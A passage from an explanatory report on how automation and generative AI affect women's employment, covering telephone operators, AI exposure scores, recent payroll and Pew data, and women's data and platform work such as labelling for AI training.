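Office machines also opened jobs to women, often without pushing men out. Light notes that women entered paid work fastest in new occupations. Before the Second World War they moved into stenography in large numbers because it had no established male workforce, while bookkeeping stayed largely male. Women were 54% of American clerical workers by 1940 and 62% by 1950.

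Historians disagree about whether these jobs took less skill than the ones they replaced. Braverman thought that office machinery generally left clerks with simpler work, and the bank's decision to move its encoding-machine operators down three grades supports his view. But Light cites Sharon Hartmann Strom, who found that women operating bookkeeping machines still used their judgement and combined several tasks, though employers did not recognise these skills. Light also cites Lisa Fine's argument that a stenographer-typist had a more challenging job than the copyist she replaced.

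The disagreement matters less for women's pay than it seems, because the ENIAC case supports Wajcman's point that employers can pay women less without simplifying their work.

### Telephone operators after the dial

None of these histories has a comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened to the same women without the machine. A study of American telephone operators does. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was among the most common jobs for American women. Nearly all the operators were young, white and American-born.

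The telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves, because the network was outgrowing the switchboards. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 10,000 subscribers make nearly 50 million, and doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the connections. The company needed more and more operators to keep up. Women's low wages did little to protect their jobs, because the number of hours a machine could save kept growing.

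Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effect of dial service because cities adopted it at different times. They used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the changes, concentrating on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed to dial. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators there fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the change.

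To find out what happened to the women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to match the old and new names. They then compared how operators fared with how other working women of similar age, family situation and neighbourhood fared in the same city, and compared that gap with the gap in cities that still had manual switchboards.

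Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years later 30% of the former operators in a city that switched to dial have jobs, compared with 36% of the similar women. In a city that kept its switchboards, the figures are 35% and 36%. The gap is six percentage points in the first city and one in the second, so dial service has reduced the operators' employment by five percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for all the women in a city, such as a local recession.

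A decade after the change, the telephone operators were less likely to be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but older women in particular tended to leave the workforce. Those who wanted to stay operators lost a good deal, because operating had been one of the few jobs that could become a career for a woman.

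Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive groups of them before and after each city's change and found no fall in their employment rate. More of them became secretaries and typists, at similar pay, while others took lower-paid work such as serving food. The limited wage data available show no significant fall in pay.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for this recovery, and the evidence best fitted the idea that employers found new work for young women once AT&T stopped hiring so many. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for these women. Other explanations fitted less well, because dial telephones did not raise productivity enough to create the jobs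 and the growth was not confined to work that complemented the new equipment.

This case offers some support to each side of the debate about AI. Automation ended a women's occupation and harmed the women in it, and no test for unequal treatment would have detected the harm. But automation did not reduce the employment of young women as a group, so the loss of a women's occupation is weak evidence that women will have less work in future.

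### Computers and the pay gap in West Germany

Computers may have helped to raise women's pay relative to men's. The economists Sandra Black and Alexandra Spitz-Oener studied West Germany from 1979 to 1999, using surveys that asked employees which tasks they did. Women's routine work, which follows fixed rules and is easier to computerise, fell sharply, while men's hardly changed. Women's non-routine analytical and interactive work, such as negotiation, also grew more than men's. These changes accounted for a substantial part of the narrowing of the pay gap, and the researchers concluded that technological change was at least partly responsible.

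This is the best evidence against the claim that office machines generally make women's work worse. It resembles what happened to Webster's secretaries, who kept the varied parts of their jobs when word processors took over the typing.

But the pay gap can also narrow because badly paid women lose their jobs. Suppose an office employs four secretaries at $30 an hour and six typists at $18, all of them women, while its men earn $36 on average. The women's average is $22.80, or 63% of the men's. If a machine replaces all six typists, the remaining women earn $30, or 83% of the men's pay, although nobody got a raise. The German surveys covered different people each time, so they can't show how many women moved into better work and how many left. Women were also becoming better educated over these years, which could have changed their tasks even without computers.

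### How far the cases apply to AI

In most of these cases, existing arrangements influenced who got the new work more than the machine did. Women programmed ENIAC because women had done the calculations by hand, London compositors kept the new keyboard work while their union was strong, and British civil servants kept women out of management regardless of their computing skills. Pay often depended more on a job's grade or the workers' bargaining power than on how difficult the work was. This supports political-economy analysis, but hiring tests and prejudiced promotion decisions also helped to maintain the division of labour.

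The cases can't show how often a new machine harms women, because historians did not choose them at random. Women also respond differently to losing a job than they did in the 1920s. Many operators would have left work within a few years anyway, which limited the harm that Feigenbaum and Gross could detect. Women now usually work for several decades, so a larger share of secretaries than of operators may have experience they can't use elsewhere and many years left before they retire.

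Feigenbaum and Gross think their findings are useful for understanding later technologies, but they note some differences. Mechanical switching only replaced labour, while AI can replace some workers and help others. Mechanical switching also eliminated operators' jobs more abruptly than most occupations at risk today are likely to disappear, but it directly affected a smaller share of all jobs than AI could.

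The biggest difference may be where displaced workers can go. Dial telephones automated the work of operators but not of typists, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could become a typist instead. Generative AI can draft letters, take minutes and analyse data, so a secretary at the insurance company who takes the evening course in data analysis may find that the same system has also reduced the demand for junior analysts.

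## Is generative AI reducing women's paid work, and would fair hiring prevent it?

If AI reduces demand for secretaries and junior analysts at the same time, women who leave the insurance company have to look for work in other occupations. Women's total employment then depends on which occupations shrink, which grow, and what share of the jobs in each goes to women, so it can fall even if every employer hires fairly.

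### How women can lose jobs when hiring is fair

Suppose the employers in one region have 1,000 clerical jobs, 80% of them held by women, and 1,000 technical jobs, 25% of them held by women. They cut 200 clerical jobs and create 200 technical ones. The cuts affect women and men proportionally, so 160 women lose clerical jobs. Women are also 25% of the applicants for the new jobs. The employers hire the same proportion of female and male applicants, which meets demographic parity, so 50 women get technical jobs.

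| | Jobs before | Women before | Jobs after | Women after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerical | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Technical | 1,000 | 250 | 1,200 | 300 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 940 |

The region has as many jobs as before, but women hold 110 fewer of them and men hold 110 more.

More generally, any change in women's employment splits into three parts:

change = Σ (*s* × Δ*N*) + Σ (*N* × Δ*s*) + Σ (Δ*N* × Δ*s*)

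Here *N* is the number of jobs in an occupation at the start, *s* is women's share of them, Δ is the change in each, and Σ is the sum over all occupations. The first part comes from occupations growing or shrinking, the second from changes in women's share of each occupation, and the third from both happening together. In the example, the whole loss comes from the first part: 0.80 × (−200) + 0.25 × 200 = −110.

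To break even, women would have to get 160 of the 200 new posts, or 80%. If 200 women and 600 men applied, the employers would have to hire 80% of the women and less than 7% of the men, which few people would call fair.

Unfair hiring would still increase the loss. If each man had twice a woman's chance of selection, women would get about 29 of the new posts and the total loss would rise from 110 jobs to 131. Correcting the bias would therefore prevent about a sixth of that loss.

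A bias-centred critic can reply that only 25% of the applicants were women because of earlier unfairness in schools, job advertisements or hiring. This unfairness could matter more than the final selection. If women were half of the applicants, they would get 100 of the new posts, and the loss would fall to 60 jobs. If a tenth of the technical staff also left each year and half of their replacements were women, women's employment would pass its old level within three years. But this takes time, and the women who lost clerical jobs may not be the ones who get technical jobs.

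So it matters whether AI is changing the size of occupations or women's share of them. On a political-economy analysis, we would expect occupations to change in size, whereas unfair hiring would change women's share.

### How researchers score exposure

Most research on AI and women's jobs starts with exposure scores. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published a widely used set in the journal *Science* in 2024. They took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, a US Labor Department database. People and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it could not do it even with that software. The occupation's score is an average over its tasks.

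Suppose a secretary has ten equally important tasks. A language model could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting letters. Three more, such as booking travel, would need software that connects the model to other systems, and the last three, such as receiving visitors, would take as long as before. The score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean the company will dismiss 55% of its secretaries, or even that it uses the software. A task that a machine takes over completely also gets the same score as one a person now does in half the time, although the effects on employment may be very different.

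The exposure score also depends on which language model rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models apply the dominant scoring method to identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. When they used the scores to estimate effects on employment in American counties, one model's scores produced a significant negative effect and another's an insignificant positive one. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers often use language models to rate thousands of tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which offers an index that other researchers can re-estimate, also uses them to measure exposure.

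Whether women's or men's jobs rank as more exposed depends on which technology is scored. Cerquitelli's comparison of language models with other AI shows this, and robots show it more clearly. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports that exposure averages 1.11 standard deviations above the mean in the American occupations with the fewest women, and 0.48 below it in those with the most. But only 18% of workers are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 43% in industries highly exposed to AI.

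Older forecasts are therefore a poor guide to the current risk. In 2018 the International Monetary Fund estimated that 11% of women's jobs in 30 countries were at high risk of automation, against 9% of men's. Its researchers assumed that routine work was the easiest to automate, but ChatGPT, released four years later, can draft letters and summarise documents.

### What the scores show about women

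The ILO brief of March 2026 covers 436 occupations, and women dominate 82 of them, according to the Moroccan news site 7news. The ILO counts 29% of those 82 as exposed to generative AI, which is about 24 occupations, and puts 16% in the highest-risk categories, which is about 13. For occupations that men dominate, the shares are 16% and 3%.

These are counts of occupations, so a small occupation counts as much as one with a million workers. One version of the ILO announcement obscures this by calling the 29% a share of "women's jobs". An earlier ILO study counted workers instead and found that, in high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk of automation made up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's. ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* reports these figures correctly, but its headline presents a difference in exposure as a prediction of job losses.

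Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's in most of the countries studied. The ILO found this in 88% of the countries it analysed, and in several, including the Philippines, more than 40% of women's employment was exposed, the Manila Bulletin (2026) reported. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares 138 countries and finds the same pattern in most of them. The largest exceptions are countries where women still work mainly in agriculture and other less exposed occupations. Low exposure there partly reflects how few women have office jobs, so it does not mean that they are better off.

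High exposure can also be an advantage. Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025), in *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, studied six economies and concluded that women were more likely than men both to benefit from AI and to have their work disrupted by it. The risk was greatest for the lowest-paid women. Among workers in jobs at higher risk of substitution, these women more often left the workforce. The figures describe past moves between jobs and inactivity, so they show who might struggle after losing a job but don't measure how many workers AI has displaced.

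The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, combined workers' exposure to AI with their ability to find other work. It calculated that about 6 million American workers would have the hardest time adapting if AI took their jobs, and that 86% of them were women, CBS News reported. Mark Muro of Brookings said the result was "more about what women do in the economy rather than what they are". That is very close to the political-economy argument, but Brookings did not predict that these workers would lose their jobs. About 70% of workers in exposed roles could probably move to a new position.

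In Sweden, too, women are overrepresented in the occupations that researchers expect generative AI to affect most. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Tåg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) used official records to simulate how this could affect the pay gap between women and men. They call the simulations mechanical because the changes in jobs and wages are assumed.

### Employment since ChatGPT

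Overall employment among American women is rising. Women now outnumber men in the workforce, as Mathis (2026) reports in *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?* Men have been leaving the workforce, while women account for nearly all of the country's recent job growth, according to Arshad (2026) in *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men*, although women still earn less. This increase doesn't rule out harm from AI, because women's employment might have risen faster without it. But anyone who says that AI has already reduced the number of women in work has to explain why the number has risen.

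The most detailed evidence on exposed occupations comes from ADP, America's largest payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. They found no evidence of widespread job losses.

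Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and little sign of an effect on basic pay.

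The decline came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The insurance company also reduced hiring when it did not advertise the twenty-five secretarial posts. A comparison of applicants misses this kind of loss because people who would have applied for an unadvertised post do not appear in the company's records.

Women are more exposed than men in this sample at every age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 65.8% of women and 50.8% of men were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The figures were lower in the government's Current Population Survey, at 37.8% and 31.4%, because firms that use ADP have a larger share of their workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Average declines were steeper for young women than for young men. Women over 40, who are the most likely to resemble the insurance company's longest-serving secretaries,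 are in age groups where exposed occupations have not clearly fallen behind.

### What Pew found

In October 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, compared women and men of all ages. It scored 480 occupations for exposure to AI and used the Current Population Survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1, gives some of the scores, which range from 0 for the least exposed occupation to 3.5. Construction labourers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09.

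For each extra point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%. These figures compare occupations one point apart, rather than following one occupation as its exposure increases. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Pew's own account, gives the estimates for the two ends of the scale:

| Exposure score | Change in men's employment | Change in women's employment |
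| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% |

Suppose a highly exposed occupation started with 500 women and 500 men. At these growth rates, it would end up with about 503 women and 589 men. Women's share would fall from 50% to 46%, even though no fewer women would be working in it. The overall figures therefore show men's employment growing in exposed occupations while women's barely changes, which is less alarming than AI destroying women's jobs.

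The picture is worse for women without a bachelor's degree, as Adkins (2026) reports in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*:

| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The estimates for graduates are not statistically significant. Among people without degrees, men in exposed occupations gained and women in them lost. These women are also more likely than men to work in such occupations, for example as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Men without degrees more often drive trucks or work in construction, so relatively few of them are in exposed occupations.

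But the figures for women are hard to reconcile. If employment fell for women in two education groups and rose only 0.7% for graduates, the average could reach +0.2% only if more than nine tenths of the women were graduates. A likely explanation is that more women had degrees in the later period. Suppose 100 women work as secretaries, 70 without degrees and 30 with. After some years of retirements and new hiring, 60 are without degrees and 40 have them. Employment among women without degrees has fallen by 14%, but there are still 100 secretaries. Rising education could therefore account for some of the decline among less educated women, though it would not explain why employment rose for men without degrees.

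Pew's comparison also starts in 2017–19, so it includes changes that happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, such as the effects of the pandemic. Pew warns that other developments affected employment and that its analysis does not show that AI caused the difference.

### Different occupations or a smaller share of the same ones?

According to FingerLakes1, Pew compared the growth in women's and men's employment within the same occupation, then checked whether the gap widened with exposure to AI. If that description is right, Pew's main finding concerns changes in women's share of jobs within occupations, the second part of the formula. The fact that women and men work in different occupations would not explain this finding and would only determine how many women and men each change affects.

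If accountancy firms hire more staff and men get most of the new jobs, the bias-centred critic would want to examine how the firms choose. Unfair selection is one possible explanation. Others are that fewer women applied, more women left, or the men had experience that the firms wanted.

The payroll data suggest a different answer for young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a monthly update of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures with ADP, and in 2026 it broke the figures down by sex. Its sample covers about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men worked in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The table shows how fast employment changed each year after ChatGPT appeared.

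| Occupations | Women aged 22–25 | Men aged 22–25 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |

Growth rates were lower for young women than for young men in both the most and the least AI-exposed occupations, so most of the gap has little to do with AI. Over the most recent year, the gap was wider in the least exposed occupations (4.7 percentage points) than in the most exposed (2.3).

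A rough calculation shows how much each factor contributes. Assume for simplicity that all jobs outside the most exposed fifth changed at the same rate as those in the least exposed. Young women's employment would then have shrunk by about 1.2% a year and young men's would have grown by about 1.0%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gap | Points a year |
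| --- | --- |
| Women's slower growth, common to both groups of occupations | 1.4 |
| More women in the most exposed occupations | 0.6 |
| Women's additional shortfall in those occupations | 0.3 |

The second figure is probably too low, because young people's employment also fell in the second most exposed fifth, where women are again overrepresented. If employment fell as much there as in the most exposed fifth, the figure would be nearly 0.8.

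The breakdown helps explain why some descriptions of the same data conflict. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, writes that most of the gap comes from the mix of occupations. The researchers conclude only that the differences *related to AI* come mainly from occupational mix. The rough figures are consistent with this, with 0.6 points from the mix and 0.3 from the additional shortfall. But the largest part of the total gap is a shortfall that is not noticeably correlated with exposure, and nobody has yet explained it. Lichtenberg lists education, industry and hours of work among the possible reasons.

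Political-economy analysis therefore better explains the part that may be due to AI, at least for young workers. Women are more likely to be in occupations where employers have cut back on hiring, and the occupational segregation that put them there predates ChatGPT by decades. However, the part that may be due to AI is less than half of the gap between young women and young men.

The Lab compared groups of occupations, not single ones, which leaves some doubt about the additional shortfall. In the most exposed fifth, the largest occupations for women include customer service representatives, accountants and human-resources specialists. For men they include software developers and managers of computer systems. Because women and men in the group tend to work in different occupations, women's employment there could fall faster even if their share of every occupation stayed the same.

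Pew's result and the Lab's don't directly contradict each other. Pew studied workers of all ages and started its comparison several years before ChatGPT, while the Lab's figures on sex differences cover people in their early twenties at firms that use ADP. Women over 25 could be losing share in exposed occupations for reasons that don't affect younger women. To settle the matter, researchers would need to track the same occupations by age, sex and education from late 2022, ideally with records covering every employer.

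### Other possible causes

Occupations exposed to AI differ from the rest in many other ways, so a fall in their employment may have another cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that these occupations also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy. It cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found employment and total wages rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI directly replaced labour. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that Lichtenberg describes attributes most of young workers' recent difficulties to a general fall in job openings.

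Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, and the decline remained when they excluded technology firms or accounted for remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made the most difference. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed before this adjustment and 9 points worse after it.

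The smaller figure could be too low, because AI may be replacing the knowledge people gain at university. The larger could be too high, because graduates may have faced other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The researchers treat the two estimates as a range.

The timing is also less clear than a graph beginning in 2022 would suggest, because exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Their position relative to other occupations improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since worsened by about 30. The first 13 points of the decline only reversed the boom, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards, which is harder to explain by the pandemic.

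Other evidence links the decline more directly to AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do whole tasks for them, and there was no similar pattern in occupations where they use it as a helper. Employment among the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the American states that use Claude most. Employers in those states may differ in other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

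A sample of ADP's customers could exaggerate women's losses by missing jobs they found in schools and hospitals, where American women disproportionately work. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagreed most on education, health and public administration, where the survey showed the exposed occupations growing faster than the others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may account for some of the disagreement.

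Exposure also doesn't measure whether anyone at a workplace uses AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workers, compared women and men in the same broad occupations, with the same employment status, industry and size of workplace. Men were still 4 percentage points more likely to use generative AI. A more recent study found a much smaller difference by late 2025, so women may have started later. If employers rewarded early users during those years, men could have gained in exposed occupations even if no employer favoured them for being men.

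### How much fair hiring could change

The Lab's figures give a rough upper limit on what equal treatment could do for young women. If it gave them the same growth rates as young men in every group of occupations, then on the earlier assumptions their employment would have grown by about 0.4% a year instead of shrinking by 1.2%. This would remove about 1.7 points of the 2.3-point gap between young women's and young men's growth rates, leaving the 0.6 points that come from women's concentration in exposed occupations.

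Equal treatment could therefore matter more than the emphasis on occupational mix suggests. But this limit assumes that discrimination causes all of women's slower growth, and there is no evidence for that. Some women may be studying longer or caring for children. AI screening tools are also unlikely to cause much of the slower growth, since Gao and colleagues found that most newer language models favoured women for entry-level interviews. If unfair selection is a large part of the problem, it is more likely to come from managers, referrals or older software, which a test of language models would not cover.

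Fair hiring also could not bring back jobs that employers no longer fill. Even if young women in the most exposed occupations did as well as young men, their employment there would still shrink by 2.5% a year.

The growing occupations offer more room for improvement. Women made up only 26% of people hired into AI occupations in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn figures that Adkins cites. In 27 countries, they held 13% of senior executive positions in AI at AI companies. These jobs can pay a premium, according to CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom*, so women's low share of them affects their pay as well as their employment.

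The American figure is close to the 25% in the example of clerical and technical jobs, but it doesn't show that employers selected unfairly. If women were 26% of applicants, employers hired women and men at equal rates. If women were 40% of applicants, a man had almost twice a woman's chance of getting a job. To raise women's share in the first case, employers would have to attract more women to apply, and those women would need the time and money to train. In the second, fair selection would immediately raise women's share of new hires from 26% to 40%. Employers could find out which case applies to them by comparing applications with hires, the kind of check that bias-centred critics have long asked for.

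## Do data work and platform work draw women in or push them out?

AI also creates many jobs that pay less and have less prestige than an engineer's, including the data work, such as labelling and transcription, that the insurance company's system depends on. Mohla and colleagues argue that the spread of such work on online platforms raises the risk that women will leave the workforce. Others think it suits mothers who can't take an ordinary job.

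Both views could be right about different women, because a platform's effect depends on what a woman would have done without it. It draws her in if she would otherwise have had no paid work, and pushes her out if it replaces her job with one that she can't live on or can't fit around her family.

### How companies buy data work

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) describes data workers who mark pedestrians and bicycles in traffic images, check an AI system's output, or decide whether a social media post is offensive. Most buyers of this work are AI developers in North America and Europe. Some post tasks on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, while others hire a contractor that recruits a team, sometimes as employees in an office.

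On an open platform, the client splits a large job into very small tasks and sets a price for each. A client with 1,000 photographs to classify may post 1,000 tasks. Workers pick tasks from a list, the client accepts or rejects each result, and the platform takes a fee. Most platforms classify the workers as self-employed, so they lack protections such as a minimum wage.

Under this arrangement, workers go unpaid while they wait for tasks and when their work is rejected. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports on ILO surveys of 3,500 workers in 75 countries, carried out in 2015 and 2017. For every hour of paid work, respondents spent an average of 20 minutes on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking qualification tests. Almost nine in ten had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12% thought all their rejections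 were justified. A rejection also lowers a worker's rating, which can shut her out of later tasks.

A woman who completes 60 tasks an hour at 10 cents each appears to earn $6 an hour. If she also spends 20 minutes searching for tasks and the client rejects one task in ten, she receives $5.40 for 80 minutes, or $4.05 an hour. In the 2017 survey, workers averaged $4.43 an hour before Berg and colleagues counted unpaid time and $3.31 after. Half the workers earned less than $2.16 an hour.

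Complaining rarely helps workers. One large client told the researcher Lilly Irani that looking at a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay. Clients often leave the checking of answers to software, which may compare three people's answers to the same task and reject the one that differs, even if it is correct.

Some data work takes much more skill and pays far better than labelling photographs. AI developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, compare a model's answers and explain which is better. Clients need to know these workers' qualifications, so a woman doing this work is harder to replace than an anonymous labeller.

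Expert work may also be open to more women than its connection with technology suggests. *Hidden inequalities* (Tubaro, Coville and colleagues, 2022) studied people doing small online tasks in France. Only 7% of the women had a background in engineering, but 46% had specialised in subjects such as health and management. A nurse could check a model's medical answers without knowing how to program. However, most research on women in data work concerns simpler tasks, so its findings on pay may not apply to experts.

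### What women told the ILO

Mohla and colleagues conclude that crowd work, in which companies offer tasks to a large group of people online, is "particularly unattractive" to women. They rely on the ILO's 2017 survey, which found that one crowd worker in three was a woman, and that 15% of women, compared with 5% of men, cited domestic care as a factor in their choice of work.

The second figure suggests instead that crowd work draws some women in. When Berg and colleagues asked crowd workers for their most important reason for doing the work, 15% of women and 5% of men answered that they could only work from home. Women were a third of the sample but about 60% of the people who gave this answer.

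A quarter of those who gave this answer did so because of health problems, so care was not the only thing keeping people at home. The report's summary links the answer to care, but it gives the women's figure as 13% without explaining the difference. Other responses do support the link. Before they started crowd work, 30% of the women and 10% of the men had been looking after children or adults who needed care. Several mothers wrote that childcare would use up whatever they could earn outside the home.

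Suppose an American mother could earn $12 an hour in a shop but would have to pay $8 an hour for childcare, leaving her $4. The median American worker on Mechanical Turk earned $5.63 an hour in 2017, counting unpaid time. If she could earn that much while her children sleep, she would be better off on the platform, even though it pays less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. If a subsidy cut the cost of childcare to $2, the shop job would leave her $10, so the platform draws her into paid work largely because childcare is expensive.

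The finding that only one worker in three was a woman is also weak evidence that women are leaving the workforce. The proportion was about half on two of the five platforms, but one in five in developing countries. Women may have rejected the work, or they may have lacked a computer or their families' permission.

Still, the survey can't rule out what Mohla and colleagues fear, because it reached only people who were using the platforms. Suppose a company moves the work of 100 female clerks onto a platform. Sixty of them continue there, 40 stop working, and 30 women who had been caring for children at home join. The number of women in work has fallen from 100 to 90. A survey of the platform would find 90 women, a third of them former carers, but would miss the 40 who stopped working. The proportion of former carers could be the same on a platform that had caused no job losses.

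To test the claim, researchers would need to follow women whose jobs had moved online. They would also need a sample with more people doing AI data work, because only 8% of respondents in the ILO survey did tasks connected with training AI, while 65% answered questionnaires or took part in experiments.

### A trial with women outside the workforce

The best evidence that data work can draw women into paid work comes from an experiment in the Indian state of West Bengal. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024), in *Bringing Work Home*, recruited 1,670 households with a woman who was not in the labour force. The women were 30 years old on average, 93% were married and 69% had never worked for pay. The researchers randomly offered some of the women a month of part-time work through Karya, an Indian platform for smartphone tasks. The tasks would help build collections of Bengali and Hindi speech for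 training language models.

The jobs differed in where the women worked, whether they could choose their hours, and whether they could look after children at the same time.

| Job offered | Women who took it |
| --- | --- |
| In an office | 14.6% |
| At home, fixed hours, no childcare while working | 29.2% |
| At home, flexible hours, no childcare while working | 28.6% |
| At home, fixed hours, childcare allowed | 45.6% |
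| At home, flexible hours, childcare allowed | 47.9% |

Working from home doubled the number of women who accepted, and allowing childcare raised it by more than half. Letting women choose their hours, which platforms often advertise as an advantage, made no significant difference. An ordinary employment contract with paid leave could therefore include the features that mattered most. The experiment shows that home-based data work attracts these women, but not that they want to be self-employed.

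For many of these women, the realistic alternative was no paid work. Jalota writes in *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?* that 60% of single women aged 25 to 29 in urban India are in the labour force, compared with 20% of married women with similar education. Only 36% of the women in West Bengal said they had the final say on whether they worked, and more than half refused even the most flexible job. Karya cites a survey of housewives in Mumbai's slums in which only 42% had permission to work from home, and fewer had permission to work further away.

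For at least some women, data work at home was a step towards working outside it. To test whether such work kept women at home, Ho and colleagues returned two to three months later and offered another randomly chosen job. Among the women now offered an office job, those who had first been offered a more flexible one were 8 percentage points more likely to start than those who had received no earlier offer. The trial was too short to show whether they stayed in work or found better jobs.

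Working at home also had drawbacks. Ho and colleagues took women who had accepted an office job and unexpectedly offered some of them, chosen at random, the chance to do it at home instead. More of these women took up the job, but when they worked at home they were 20% slower and 4% less accurate, and their stretches of uninterrupted work were 25% shorter. They were paid by the task, so working more slowly meant earning less.

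### Men's work in some countries, women's in others

Casilli and colleagues studied data workers in four countries between 2018 and 2023. They found that most were men in two countries and women in the other two.

| Country | Questionnaires | Who does the work | Its place in their income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | 283 | Two thirds men | Main source for three quarters |
| Madagascar | 296 | Over two thirds men | Wages from small local companies, about half of them a performance bonus |
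| Brazil | 477 | Almost two thirds women | Only source for about a third |
| France | 909 | Mostly women | Extra income for over two thirds |

In Venezuela, inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, and the platforms paid in hard currency. Even badly paid tasks therefore compared well with other jobs, and young men with degrees in subjects such as engineering did them full-time. Madagascar's data workers were also mostly young male graduates. They usually had better wages and social protection than workers in the informal sector, though their wages were low for the cost of living in the capital.

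In Brazil and France, which are richer, data work mostly supplemented other income for people who struggled to earn enough from ordinary jobs. Brazilian data workers had family incomes about 30% below the national average, and 40% of them were unemployed, informally employed or without an occupation. In France, more than one in five data workers lived below the poverty line. Women with children were common in both groups.

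The Brazilian sample and many of the Venezuelans came from the same platform, Microworkers, though in different years, so the platform's design alone can't explain why men predominated in one country and women in the other. A more likely reason is what people could earn elsewhere. Men seem to take more of the work where it is one of the best jobs available, much as they did when computer work gained prestige in the British civil service. But four countries are too few to establish a rule, and the samples came from particular platforms and companies.

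More recent fieldwork in Bangladesh is consistent with this pattern. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months with platform workers there between 2024 and 2025. People in poor communities often regarded the work as a prestigious technology job, although its pay was low and unreliable. Of the 34 participants, 28 were men. Half of the men and none of the women did web development, while four of the six women labelled data. The researchers recruited participants through training centres, charities and social media, so these proportions can't be generalised to the whole country.

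Rahman and Sultana also describe an obstacle to promotion that affects both sexes. Some clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements or forbade them to show finished work in their portfolios. A woman who has labelled data for two years may then have little to show an employer.

Tubaro (2026) writes in *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, an overview of the field, that women remain less present than men in digital labour, especially in developing countries, and earn less even in data work they can do at home. She asks what limits women's involvement when flexibility ought to make the work attractive, but leaves the question to further research. The trial in West Bengal gives part of the answer for India. Flexible work attracts many women, but some families object to women doing any paid work.

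### Equal prices, unequal pay

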